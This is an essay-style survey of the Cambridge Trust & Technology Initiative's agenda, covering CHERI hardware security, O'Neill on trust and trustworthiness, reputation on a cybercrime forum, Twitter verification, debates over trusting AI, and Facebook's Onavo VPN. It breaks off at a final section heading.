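# The Cambridge Trust &amp; Technology Initiative's research agenda on trust, distrust and power

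## The initiative and its stated research agenda

The Trust & Technology Initiative was a University of Cambridge network for people studying trust and distrust in digital technology, and the power of those who build and own it. Its members included computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists. It was a Strategic Research Initiative, a university label for work that crosses departments. The committee lists in *Digital Future(s)* (2020), the last of its three booklets, are dated 2018–2020.

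The initiative opened on 20 September 2018 with an afternoon of talks at Robinson College. The Trust & Technology Initiative's launch programme (2018) had sessions on systems, society, and law and policy, and a member of the executive spoke near the start of each. Simon Moore, a computer engineer, and Jat Singh, whose work combines computer science and law, co-chaired the initiative. Jennifer Cobbe, who has a doctorate in law, coordinated it. Laura James, an engineer who had worked in start-ups and humanitarian work, helped to set it up and stayed part time for the first year. Ella McPherson, a sociologist, studies how human rights investigators check digital evidence. Andrea Lorenz joined as coordinator in 2020. All of them except McPherson worked in the Department of Computer Science and Technology, so the network was based among technologists, but its steering committee was much broader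 and included a quantum physicist and a former member of parliament.

The organisers called the initiative a "big tent". By 2020 they were explaining that volunteers from different disciplines proposed activities, and that members' own interests and projects guided the work. The initiative held symposia, set up a reading group and a special interest group on disinformation, and ran a webinar series with the university's business school during the pandemic. It had no research programme with agreed hypotheses, and joining did not commit members to a common position. Its agenda therefore consists of a few short statements made in the initiative's own name and a larger body of essays that represent only their authors' views.

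### Aims and themes

The Trust & Technology Initiative's 2018 booklet opens with three aims:

- to study how trust and distrust work, and how they bear on internet technologies, society and power;
- to guide the design and governance of new technology towards trustworthiness while it is still in research and development;
- to promote "informed, critical, and engaging voices" that support individuals, communities and institutions as technology spreads through society.

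The second aim includes the claim that lawyers and sociologists usually encounter a technology once it is on sale, when changing it is expensive. The initiative wanted to involve them earlier, and thought its combination of deep technical work with social science made that possible.

The Trust & Technology Initiative listed its themes under its aims. Its 2019 booklet repeats the 2018 wording of both, but the 2020 booklet has a new version.

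| Themes in 2018 and 2019 | Themes in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| "Relationships and interplays between technology and society", together with legal, ethical and political frameworks, in sectors such as transport, healthcare and finance | The same phrase on technology and society, with no list of sectors; legal, ethical and political frameworks become a theme of their own |
| "The nature of trust and distrust", including trust in technology and trust through technology, for individuals, organisations and societies | "The nature of trust in technology, and through technology" |
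| "Rigorous technical foundations, for resilient, secure and safe computer systems", with AI and robotics among the examples | "Technical foundations of more trustworthy computer systems" |
| No separate list of current concerns | Current concerns: the societal implications of AI, and "organisational dominance, power and responsibility in the digital space" |

Two of these changes matter. In 2018 the Initiative mentioned artificial intelligence as one example of a computer system that needed sound engineering, but by 2020 the effects of AI on society were one of its main concerns. Power had been a single word at the end of the first aim, and the later wording attributed it to dominant organisations. The shift was already visible in 2019 at the Trust & Technology Initiative's second symposium, held at Churchill College. The sessions there covered automation and society, critical perspectives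 on innovation, and technology and democracy, and none corresponded to the launch event's session on systems.

Distrust was half of the second theme in 2018 but is missing from the 2020 themes. It appears in the introduction to the 2020 booklet, but as a description of the public mood. This is a loss, if only to the written agenda, because several of the essays treat distrust as a sensible response to power and not as a symptom to cure.

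### The three booklets

The booklets contain 34 pieces: fifteen from 2018, eight from 2019 and eleven from 2020. The Trust & Technology Initiative's website describes them as essays and opinion pieces by academics, policy makers and practitioners. For the first two booklets, the organisers asked researchers for their thoughts before the annual event. Most pieces are one to four pages long, but one, a set of excerpts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, fills more than twenty pages of the first booklet.

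The essays are of different kinds, and a claim may rest on a dataset or only on its author's judgement. In the 2020 booklet, Alice Hutchings summarises a study of 190,000 contracts on a cybercrime market, while Jennifer Gabrys sets out the questions for a pilot project on citizens' data that her team had yet to carry out. Other essays argue a case, describe a research group or reflect on an experience.

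### Why mix the disciplines?

James made the argument for mixing in *Talking about trust* (2018). In conversations around Cambridge, the initiative's team had repeatedly encountered "real misconceptions about basic ideas of trust", which hindered collaboration. James's main example is that technology developers, like politicians, often assume that trust can be built and that more of it is better. Psychologists and political scientists find this naive. Democracies expect citizens to distrust politicians some of the time, and have checks and balances for that reason. An engineer and a political scientist could therefore agree to work on "trust in technology" when the engineer wants to raise trust and the political scientist wants to find out whether the technology deserves any.

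The initiative won a research grant from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to work on this problem. In a blog post, *Trust and Technology* (2018), James wrote that the project would survey research on trust across disciplines, collect case studies that people outside those disciplines could relate to, and publish the results under an open licence. The case studies would cover subjects such as online media, conspiracy theories, confidence tricks and open source communities. James acknowledged that such collaboration is "extremely hard" because the partners differ in values, working habits and vocabulary, and described the project as a small part of the answer.

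The project would show the different facets of trust, so that each culture and community could see what the others meant by it. It would not seek a single definition, which James thought impossible because these groups have had such different experiences of trust that no wording would make sense to all of them.

James bases the diagnosis on a set of conversations and does not count collaborations that failed. But Frens Kroeger, a trust researcher at Coventry University, reported something similar in the 2020 booklet. Kroeger had helped to compile a bibliography of work on trust in AI, and found that most of the papers "were not communicating with each other in any meaningful way". Kroeger proposed a stricter remedy than James, who wanted to display the variety of meanings. Technologists, in Kroeger's view, should take up the concepts that trust research had already worked out. The two remedies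 are partly compatible, because a project can do without a universal definition and still require each study to state its own. A project that only displayed the variety of meanings would not resolve Kroeger's complaint.

Lily Hands, then a doctoral student in law, describes in the 2020 booklet how a reading group that mixed disciplines influenced Hands's work. Cobbe convened the group, on law, technology and society, with Christopher Markou of the law faculty, and its members came from law, computer science, sociology and economics. One of the first texts was Marshall McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, which argues that a medium shapes human relations whatever content it carries. Hands applied this idea to law and asked, if law has always worked in natural language, what happens to a system built on a concept of justice when its medium becomes binary code. That question became part of Hands's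 first-year report. The group's discussions also persuaded Hands that law not only reacts to technology but also helps to determine which technologies come into existence and how people use them. Hands thought, for instance, that property and contract law had helped new technologies to make the economic system more extractive and less democratic than earlier forms of capitalism.

This is one participant's testimony, printed by the network whose coordinator ran the group, and Hands admits to having no answer yet to the question that started the research. It does show a legal thesis borrowing something specific from media theory, which might well not have happened through a law seminar.

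### CHERI, the engineering strand

Moore contributed an essay to every booklet. The work behind these essays is the most concrete part of the agenda. It concerns CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design that confines each part of a program to the memory it needs.

A program keeps its data in memory and finds each item by its address. On an ordinary processor, an address is just a number. Any code in a running program can produce a number, and if it matches a valid location, the code can use whatever is there. Attackers exploit this. For example, if a messaging program has a flaw in the part that displays pictures, a malicious picture can make that part compute the wrong address and read a password stored elsewhere in the program.

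CHERI replaces the bare number with a capability. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) explains that a capability holds an address, the range of memory that software may use it to reach, and permissions to read, write or execute there. The processor checks the capability at every access. Software can narrow a capability but never widen it. Software also cannot forge one, because the hardware keeps a hidden marker beside each genuine capability and clears the marker as soon as anything overwrites part of the capability. In the example, the picture code would hold capabilities for the picture and little else, so its attempt to reach the password would fail. Programmers can also use this principle, called least privilege, to divide a program into sealed compartments. Moore dates the idea to the 1960s and notes that earlier computers supported it badly.

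The project began in 2010 as a collaboration between Cambridge and SRI International, a Californian research institute, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA. In the 2018 booklet Moore put the American funding at tens of millions of dollars. He said no company had done the work because hardware and software are separate industries, and neither can redesign the boundary between them alone. In 2019 the British government set up Digital Security by Design, a programme to move CHERI out of the laboratory, with £70m of public money and £117m from industry. As part of the programme, the chip designer Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, which went out to companies for testing in January 2022. Microsoft's engineers note that nobody wants to adapt software to a processor that has no market, or to sell a processor that has no software. The programme's funding addressed this problem.

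To support the case for CHERI, Moore's 2020 essay says that Matt Miller of Microsoft concluded in a 2019 talk that CHERI would have mitigated over 70% of all the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software in the previous ten years. Microsoft's own publications do not support this claim. In *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), Gavin Thomas of the Microsoft Security Response Center cites the same talk for the finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogues each year are memory-safety errors, meaning errors that let a program use memory wrongly. That figure is the share of vulnerabilities that are memory-safety errors, not the share that CHERI would mitigate, and Thomas does not mention CHERI.

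In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) examined the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. If memory-safety errors made up 70% of all vulnerabilities in that year too, that is a little under half of the total. Microsoft's 2022 article gives a lower estimate for the design as it then stood, around 43% of the vulnerabilities reported in 2019, rising to almost 70% once researchers had finished a further protection against programs that keep using memory after releasing it. The article does not specify whether those percentages refer to all reports or only to memory-safety ones. If they refer only to memory-safety ones, the share of all vulnerabilities is smaller still.

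Moore seems to have conflated the two figures. The corrected number is still very good for a single change to a processor, but it comes from an assessment done on paper, and Joly and colleagues also wrote working attacks against software on a simulated CHERI machine. When CHERI blocks an illegal access, the only safe response is often to shut down the affected part of the program, so an attacker who can no longer steal data may still cause a crash.

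Moore's stated ambition in 2020 was to change the entire computer industry. Six years later that has not happened, but the project continues. Moore now helps to lead the CHERI Research Centre, which opened at Cambridge in 2025 with government support. In November 2025 the national funding body UKRI announced another £21m to help bring the technology into use. Commercial chips for embedded devices have also begun to arrive. Also in November 2025, a developer at the start-up SCI Semiconductor reported in CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) that the company's first chips were on their way back from the factory, with mass production to follow in 2026. The company raised £5m in September 2026 to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News, in *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026).

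The CHERI Alliance, which promotes CHERI, found in its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that adoption was growing but still consisted mostly of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. It lists obstacles including a shortage of production chips, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand. The standoff of 2019 has only partly eased.

### After 2020

The newest item on the stored copy of the Trust & Technology Initiative's news page dates from 21 December 2020. It advertises research funding from the Data Trusts Initiative, then a new venture of the computer science department with collaborators at Birmingham. The Trust & Technology Initiative's home page still describes the network in the present tense, and the university's Centre for Science and Policy still lists it with its 2018 aims. None of these pages includes a closure notice or names a successor.

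The organisers do not seem to have planned to end the initiative. In the 2020 booklet, they invited new members and hoped to start conversations "beyond the 2020 horizon". Most probably, the initiative's term ran out and a network that depended on volunteers became inactive without anyone announcing it.

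## Trust and trustworthiness

In excerpts that the Trust & Technology Initiative reprinted in 2018, O'Neill argues that people need to be able to trust what deserves trust and withhold it from everything else. When she gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, politicians and journalists widely agreed that Britain faced a crisis of trust and needed to restore it. O'Neill doubted that the crisis existed and thought that restoring trust was the wrong aim.

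### O'Neill's argument

O'Neill begins by saying that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." A shopkeeper has to trust a customer who buys on credit, but not one who pays cash. Institutions try to create guarantees by checking people, but the checking has to stop somewhere. If auditors examine a company's accounts, somebody has to trust the auditors, and if a second set of auditors checks the first, somebody has to trust the second set.

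McPherson's essay in the same booklet applies this to phones. Parents whose child walked home from school used to have to trust the child and everyone the child met on the way. Now they can follow the journey on a tracking app, so a guarantee replaces trust. But McPherson notes that the app guarantees only the phone's location. The child may have left it at a friend's house, and the map does not show who is walking with the child. The parents also now rely on the app's maker, whom few of them could check. McPherson worries that technology can displace the way people usually build trust, which is by showing each other over time how they behave. A child whose parents watch every journey has fewer chances to show that watching is unnecessary. McPherson adds that this loss matters where trust is good for people, and that trust is not always good for them.

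If trust operates without guarantees, some of it will go to the wrong people, including the con artists and embezzlers who depend on it. More trust cannot be the goal, because some of the extra trust would go to them. O'Neill later illustrated this in her half of *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing she shared with Bardrick, the head of the bank Citi's British business. Bernie Madoff cheated hundreds of investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. They lacked well-placed mistrust, and nobody would suggest that they should have trusted him more.

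To place trust well, people need information about a claim and whoever is making it, and a way to test both. O'Neill's model is conversation. Socrates refused to publish because readers cannot question an author who is not there. In a market, a buyer who gets rotten apples knows which stall sold them and does not go back. At a distance, people similarly need to be able to trace a specific claim to a particular source and check that source's honesty and reliability. Having many sources is no substitute, because sources copy each other, and a second newspaper that repeats the first adds no evidence.

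O'Neill also distinguishes deception from error. A passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith has not deceived anyone, because deception requires an intent to mislead. O'Neill regards that intent as the main threat to trust, so she would rather reduce lying than secrecy and is sceptical that transparency will restore trust.

The argument explains well why "more trust" is a bad target, but it leaves a practical difficulty that O'Neill acknowledges. Patients who consent to an operation usually cannot assess the medical evidence, so they have to trust the surgeon's explanation before they consent. Checking reduces how much people must take on trust but does not eliminate it. Most app users are in the same position as the patient, but have no surgeon to question. O'Neill explains that it would help them to have claims that they, or someone they have reason to trust, can check,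 but does not explain who should provide them.

### Trustworthiness as the thing to judge

O'Neill draws the distinction more sharply in a later TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, where she says that "trust is the response" and trustworthiness is what people have to judge. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone or something, while trustworthiness belongs to whoever or whatever they rely on, so either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives an example of each case. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very probably trusted her. In the opposite case, prejudice about race or gender leads people to disbelieve someone who is honest and well informed.

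The 2017 briefing sets out three standards for judging trustworthiness: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant task, and reliability, which means being honest and competent consistently. The judgement is always about a particular matter. For example, O'Neill says in the lectures that she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

James introduced these standards to the initiative. In the blog post *Trust and Technology*, James credits O'Neill with the advice to think more about trustworthiness and less about trust. The version on the initiative's website defines trustworthiness as the quality of "technology, systems and organisations" that are honest, competent and reliable, and calls it "a more valuable concept than trust".

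The definition gives a reason for James's complaint about developers who simply want more trust. A company can raise trust with a friendlier design or a reassuring advertisement without making its product any safer, but to be trustworthy it has to change the product or its own conduct. Companies can still work to gain trust. James Bardrick, the banker who wrote the other half of O'Neill's briefing, says that a firm cannot demand trust, even when it believes it deserves it, and has to earn it in other people's eyes. This is compatible with the complaint, provided the firm earns trust with evidence.

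James's wording stretches standards that O'Neill had applied to people and institutions. A processor can be reliable, and CHERI may make one more so, but a processor can't make promises. The standard of honesty seems to apply instead to the company that describes and sells it. This distinction matters little for a chip, but much more for AI.

### Who trusts what, and in what respect?

Kroeger's 2020 essay complicates the preference for trustworthiness. Most people who use a technology do not know how it works and do not need to. They expect it to do its job, and Kroeger regards that expectation as trust, so all technology depends on trust. But a technology that works perfectly can still fail because people reject it, and a badly flawed one can spread around the world because people trust it wrongly. Making a system trustworthy therefore solves only part of the problem. Someone also has to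 find out how people decide what to trust, which engineers cannot learn by testing the system.

According to Kroeger in the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet, much research on technology uses "trust" in its title but then examines security, confidentiality or risk. As a minimum remedy, Kroeger proposes asking of every study "who trusts what, and in what respect?"

A survey that reports what percentage of people in a country trust driverless cars can combine answers that mean different things. Suppose two people say they don't trust the cars. One thinks the car might crash, while the other thinks it is safe but expects the manufacturer to misuse records of every journey. Better brakes might change the first person's answer but not the second's. What people mean by trust also depends on how the cars affect them. A cyclist wants to know whether the car will notice bicycles, which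 a passenger may never think about. A rental company cares about reliability and running costs, and an insurer wants to know who is legally liable after an accident.

The "what" is the hardest part to specify. People who say they distrust an algorithm may distrust the software, its purpose or the organisation behind it. Kroeger mentions algorithms that make recommendations on bail, school grades and children's social care. Some critics distrust the training data, while others suspect that the agency is using a computer's recommendation to make a political decision look objective. Better training data would address the first concern but might make the second group more suspicious.

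Kroeger also objects to studies that count how many people adopt a technology and call the result trust. People can adopt a technology without fully trusting it, like an employee who uses scheduling software that their employer requires but keeps a private record in case it is wrong. Someone else may think driverless cars are safe but be unable to afford one. Adoption depends on price, need and the alternatives as well as on trust, so a rise in users could come from any of them. O'Neill gives more weight than Kroeger to what people do, but only where they have a real choice.

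The essay is short and does not analyse any survey in detail, and Kroeger, as a trust researcher, has an interest in concluding that technologists should read more trust research. The driverless-car example holds despite these limitations, however, and does not conflict with O'Neill, who had already complained that pollsters ask whether people trust a profession in general, when most people trust some of its members in some matters.

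### Reputation on a cybercrime market

Hutchings's essay in the 2020 booklet applies these ideas to trade between online criminals, where general trust would be foolish. A criminal who is cheated cannot complain to the police or sue, and can hardly threaten violence against someone anonymous and far away. Newcomers also face what economists call the cold start problem, in which they need a reputation to trade but can only gain one by trading.

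The essay summarises Vu, Hughes and colleagues' *Turning Up the Dial* (2020), which Hutchings co-wrote. The paper studies the market on Hack Forums, a large, long-running forum where members used to advertise deals and then complete them elsewhere. After widespread complaints about cheating, the administrators introduced a system in June 2018 that logged each deal as a contract. The two parties could rate each other or open a dispute, and other members could look up the contract for a small fee. The researchers collected 188,236 contracts from a two-year span, which they divided into three periods.

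| Period | Dates | Rule | Pattern of trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up | June 2018 to February 2019 | Contracts voluntary | Heavy traders dealt mostly with each other, and small traders with other small traders |
| Stable | March 2019 to 10 March 2020 | Contracts compulsory | Heavy traders acquired large numbers of small customers |
| Covid-19 | 11 March to 30 June 2020 | Contracts compulsory | Trade of most kinds rose briefly, and became more concentrated on heavy traders |

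Vu and colleagues grouped the members who accepted their first contract in the stable period by their activity. Almost 98% fell into a group whose typical member accepted one contract and was active for less than a day. The other 122 people typically accepted 49 contracts and were active for 250 days. Most of these busy traders solved the cold start problem by building their reputations through currency exchanges. Hutchings reports that most newcomers began with small exchanges, such as PayPal money for Bitcoin, and did more as others came to trust them. The paper supports this only for the busy group, and does not show how many of the newcomers who left had tried the same route.

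A log of past deals is close to what O'Neill asks for, because a trader can trace a reputation to particular transactions with particular people. It is also better evidence than an average star rating. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, O'Neill (2019) accepts consumer rankings as a guide only when a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. One-off deals between self-selected criminals meet neither condition.

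But traders could check less than the system seemed to offer. About 88% of contracts were private, so other members could see who had dealt with whom but not what they had exchanged. The researchers examined 163 deals with stated values above $1,000. They confirmed the value of only half and found that the real value was different, and usually lower, in 43%. Vu and colleagues warn that a cheat could find someone else's Bitcoin payment and enter it in a contract as proof of a deal. Some sellers gave goods away in return for a recommendation.

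Members also applied a double standard. In the stable period, first-time users with bad ratings completed fewer contracts, but established users with bad ratings were not affected in the same way. This could be sensible, because one complaint among hundreds of deals means less than one among two. But it also protected the users who already dominated the market, where about 5% of users took part in over 70% of the contracts. The forum's administrators gained control too, because they ran the log and could settle disputes. The system therefore moved part of the problem of trust to them, much as O'Neill argues about auditors.

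The market also shows why Kroeger's qualifier "in what respect" matters when describing someone as trustworthy. A seller of stolen accounts may be honest with buyers, and that honesty makes the trade worse for everyone else. Vu and colleagues therefore discuss how to damage trust on such markets, and suggest that fake negative reviews would work best early, before trade concentrates around a few established traders.

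### Twitter's verified badge

The blue badge on Twitter originally recorded the company's decision that an account was authentic and of public interest, whereas the criminals' log recorded behaviour. McPherson wrote in 2018 that human rights investigators have to decide quickly whether a post about an atrocity is genuine, but verification takes time and knowledge. An investigator might therefore use the badge as a shortcut to establish who had posted.

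McPherson objects that Twitter's policy for awarding the badge named fields such as acting, fashion, government, journalism and sport, so the badge went to "a pretty elite (and gendered) subset" of users. A witness with no public profile could be as honest as a television presenter but would still have to wait for slower checks. The designers of such a signal build their own idea of credibility into it, which disadvantages people who do not fit that idea. The essay gives no figures on the badge's distribution and does not measure how far investigators relied on it, but the argument holds without this evidence. The disadvantage resembles the prejudice that Durán and Pozzi describe, except that here a company's rule causes the mismatch between honesty and apparent credibility.

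In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began to sell the badge for about $8 a month. Within days an impostor used a paid badge to pose as the drug company Eli Lilly and announce that insulin was now free. In April 2023 Twitter began to remove the old badges from accounts that did not pay. These changes dealt with McPherson's complaint in a sense, since obscurity no longer disqualified anyone, but an investigator could now infer little more from a badge than that the account had a subscription.

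In December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, one of which concerned the paid badge. The Commission found that X deceived users by calling accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them. The Act forbids platforms from falsely claiming to have verified users, though it does not require them to verify anyone. The ruling fits O'Neill's distinction well, since a misleading badge gives users a false reason to trust, whereas the absence of a badge leaves them uninformed.

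McPherson's two concerns therefore conflict. A stricter test makes a badge more informative but excludes more people who cannot meet it. A free identity test open to anyone would ease the conflict, but someone would have to pay for the checking. Human rights investigators also still use the older method of face-to-face interviews. They told McPherson's colleagues that these remained the gold standard, partly because meeting in person lets the witness judge the investigator too.

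### Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

James's definition assumes that a technology can be trustworthy, but many philosophers deny that AI can be. Durán and Pozzi explain in their survey of the dispute that most accounts treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Patients rely on a doctor's training, for example, but they also expect the doctor to act in their interest. People who merely rely on something, such as a lamp, feel let down when it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed, as they might if a friend revealed a secret.

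Sceptics argue that AI cannot supply the extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance. Goodwill would require the system to have motives, and a moral obligation would require it to be something that people can properly blame. A third account defines trust as a reasonable prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that definition, but then trust hardly differs from reliance, so some sceptics would rather speak of "reliable AI". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds a practical worry, that companies will blame their systems for the companies' own failures. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) likewise recommends directing trust towards those who can respond to it and whom others can hold responsible.

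Those who defend the idea of trusting AI have looked for something that separates trust from reliance without requiring the system to have a mind. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argue that a doctor who checks each of a system's recommendations merely relies on it, and that trust begins when the doctor stops checking. Durán and Pozzi reply, reasonably, that it is unclear why this should turn reliance into something else. Philip Nickel proposes that doctors trust a system when they give it some of their authority to decide and expect it to work as it should. The developers have the duty to make it work. This avoids treating software as a moral agent, but Durán and Pozzi point out that the doctor may then really be trusting the developers. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion, but it is harder to defend when a system goes on learning, because the system may fail in ways its developers could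 not have foreseen.

More recent papers no longer treat the machine in isolation. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, extend trust to technical objects by analogy and locate trustworthiness in a network in which people still play a fundamental part. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that public trust in AI depends on politicians, the media, universities and governments, and that policymakers should first restore trust in democratic institutions. This dependence is plausible, but the advice returns to the goal that O'Neill rejected unless the institutions also become more trustworthy.

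Part of the dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means relying on something without a guarantee, people obviously trust AI systems, and can do so well or badly. The substantial disagreement is about honesty. Testers can measure whether a diagnostic system is competent and whether it stays competent. But O'Neill defines deception by intention, so a system without intentions can give false answers without being dishonest. The question is then whether the company is honest, since it may or may not have described the system's limits truthfully. James's definition still works if its three standards apply to the system together with the organisation that runs it, and Kroeger's separation of software, purpose and organisation provides a way to divide that judgement.

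Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that definitions confining trust to people also limit our ability to distrust things that are not agents. A patient may believe that a hospital is honest and still think that its diagnostic system is unfit for the job. People would ordinarily call that judgement "distrust", but the sceptics' definitions would rule out this use of the word.

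## Distrust and power

In *Talking about trust*, on the Trust & Technology Initiative's website, James draws a comparison with democracy, where checks and balances allow for distrust of politicians, and writes that the public often does not trust them "partly because of the power they wield". Elections, courts and a free press let people live under a government they distrust, because somebody can stop or remove it. Distrust also keeps those checks in use, since voters who believed everything a minister said would have little reason to read an auditor's report.

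A dominant technology company has no exact equivalent. Its users do not elect its managers, and its shareholders may be unable to remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company. James wants "a balance of power with means of protection and redress" and asks whether the internet's new centres of power need their own governance structures, but does not describe any.

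The most familiar check on a company's power is that customers leave, which works only if they can. The law is another check. In the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet, Julian Huppert, the former member of parliament on the steering committee, argues for stronger legislation. Any overly powerful organisation can do immense harm, on purpose or by accident, and nobody can be sure that its next leaders will be as benevolent as the present ones. But Huppert also calls legislation a blunt instrument that only sets a minimum, and thinks large organisations find more complicated rules easier to game. A rival company can also act as a check, as Apple did with Facebook in 2018, though presumably only when that suits its own interests.

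### Does continued use show trust?

In the lectures that the Trust & Technology Initiative reprinted in 2018, O'Neill argues that what people do is usually better evidence of trust than what they tell pollsters. In 2002 Britons said they distrusted companies, hospital consultants and the police, but they still drank the tap water, complained when hospitals delayed their operations, and called the police when in trouble. People who seriously distrusted tap water could have boiled it or bought bottled water, but few people did.

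O'Neill makes one exception, for people who have no choice about using something. Their use of it is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. The only other evidence is what they say, which O'Neill also considers unreliable because people can express mistrust without giving anything up.

In *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative* (2018), the text of a talk given at the launch event, James warns, "Do not mistake use for trust." James recalls an event where everyone seemed to agree that the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, listens all the time and reports what it hears to Amazon, though about half of those present had one at home.

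O'Neill's exception does not cover the Echo, because people can time an egg without one. By her test, then, the owners trusted it more than they admitted. Kroeger's question about who trusts what, and in what respect, is more useful here. The owners relied on the speaker to play music, but did not rely on Amazon to keep their conversations private. They kept one at home because they wanted the music more than they feared the listening, so owning one is weak evidence of whether they thought Amazon was honest.

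Richard Dent, a sociologist, called this pattern "digital trust dissonance" in the 2018 booklet. Dent cites an unnamed survey in which 81% of respondents had little or no confidence that Facebook would protect their data and privacy. That year, it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook still reported no fall in daily or monthly users.

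Dent's main explanation is lock-in. Someone may trust the makers of Open Office more than Microsoft, but will soon find that a colleague cannot open their documents. People may also fail to see the harm. A patient's health records could reach an employer or a credit-scoring company without the patient finding out. People also discount harm that seems distant or that they share with millions of others.

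Lock-in makes Dent's view compatible with O'Neill's. A person who stays on Facebook because the whole family makes its plans there has little choice, so O'Neill would not treat staying as evidence of trust. "Dissonance" is then a slightly misleading word, because a person can consistently dislike a service and need it. Dent's other two explanations are harder to reconcile with O'Neill's view. Users who overlook or discount a harm could leave, so O'Neill would have to count them as trusting Facebook. But she also thinks people need evidence to place trust well, and these users have very little. Their behaviour shows that they rely on Facebook, but not whether they would if they knew more.

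Users can also stay on a platform but change how they use it. In the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2019 booklet, John Naughton, a historian of the internet and newspaper columnist, cites Pew Research Center figures on Facebook. About 69% of Americans still used it, but 54% of adult users had adjusted their privacy settings after the scandal. Changing a setting is an action, so by O'Neill's test it is some evidence of distrust, but a count of active users would not show it.

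An American court has since considered whether Facebook's users are locked in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued in 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that users had put up with more adverts because they lacked alternatives. *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) explains that this did not convince the judge. In November 2025 he ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta, Facebook's owner, currently holds a monopoly. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he found ample evidence that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, and concluded that falling user sentiment reflected the company's brand and not the quality of its products. The FTC has appealed, and more than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Federal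 Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

The ruling weakens the claim that Facebook's users have no alternative, but only for some of what they do there. Someone who wants short videos can switch to TikTok, while a parent whose school group meets on Facebook cannot take the group along. The judge's view of the surveys resembles O'Neill's "culture of suspicion", in which people repeat to pollsters what they have heard in the news. It also fits Dent's observation, since it implies people can think badly of the company and still like the app.

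The judge also considered the ad-free versions of Meta's apps, which Europeans can buy for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 on a phone. Fewer than 0.01% of users had subscribed, which he took as a sign that adverts don't bother people much. This is weak evidence about trust, because someone who doubts what Meta does with personal data has no obvious reason to think a subscription would change it.

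### Onavo Protect

Naughton's 2018 essay concerns a virtual private network (VPN) that people installed because they were worried about privacy. A VPN encrypts what a phone sends and passes it through the VPN operator's server, so the owner of a café's public wifi can't see what a customer is doing online. But the VPN operator can see which apps and sites the phone contacts, so the customer has to trust the operator instead of the café.

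Facebook bought the Israeli company Onavo in 2013. In 2018 it offered Onavo's VPN, Onavo Protect, to some American iPhone users under the heading "Protect". The app was described as keeping users and their data safe, but the description didn't mention that Facebook would log which apps and websites they opened, to learn how they used other companies' services. The terms and conditions disclosed that Onavo analysed this traffic, though Naughton wonders whether non-technical users understood what that meant. In August 2018 Apple decided that the app broke its rules on data collection. Facebook then removed it from Apple's store, as Naughton explains in a blog version of the essay, *The political economy of trust*, but Android users could still download it.

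Naughton concludes that a technology's political economy, meaning who owns it, how they make money from it and whose interests that serves, may matter more than its engineering. The same encryption can protect customers if the company earns its money from subscriptions, but expose them if the company wants to study its rivals. The blog version mentions that Naughton uses a VPN on every device and never joins an open wifi network without one, so the objection is to the owner rather than the technology.

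Later findings support most of this account. In December 2018 a committee of the British parliament published documents showing that Facebook had used Onavo's figures to follow the growth of WhatsApp before buying it. In 2023 two Meta subsidiaries admitted in the Federal Court of Australia that their app store listings were liable to mislead the public. The judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (Abraham, 2023), quotes internal documents that describe the app as "a business intelligence tool" and its users as a sample about whom the company could "know nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device". Meta received the data in anonymised and aggregated form, but it could use an algorithm to combine a person's Onavo data with their Facebook account. The terms of service disclosed that Onavo would use the data for other purposes, but the court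 held that this was too far removed from the promises in the listings.

The ACCC, the regulator that brought the case, states in *20m penalty for Meta companies for conduct liable to mislead consumers* that Australians had installed the app more than 270,000 times. The court ordered each subsidiary to pay A$10m and dismissed the case against Meta itself. Abraham notes that a penalty should be too large for a company to accept as a cost of doing business. The A$20m total was roughly what Meta earned in an hour that year. The judgment also came four years after the service had closed, whereas Apple had acted while people were still using it.

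The Onavo case shows convincingly that good engineering is not enough. It is weaker evidence that political economy matters more, because Naughton chose a product whose owner's interests plainly conflicted with its users'. One such case cannot show how often that conflict does more damage than bad engineering. The memory errors that CHERI blocks let attackers in regardless of who owns the software.

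### Dependence on powerful companies

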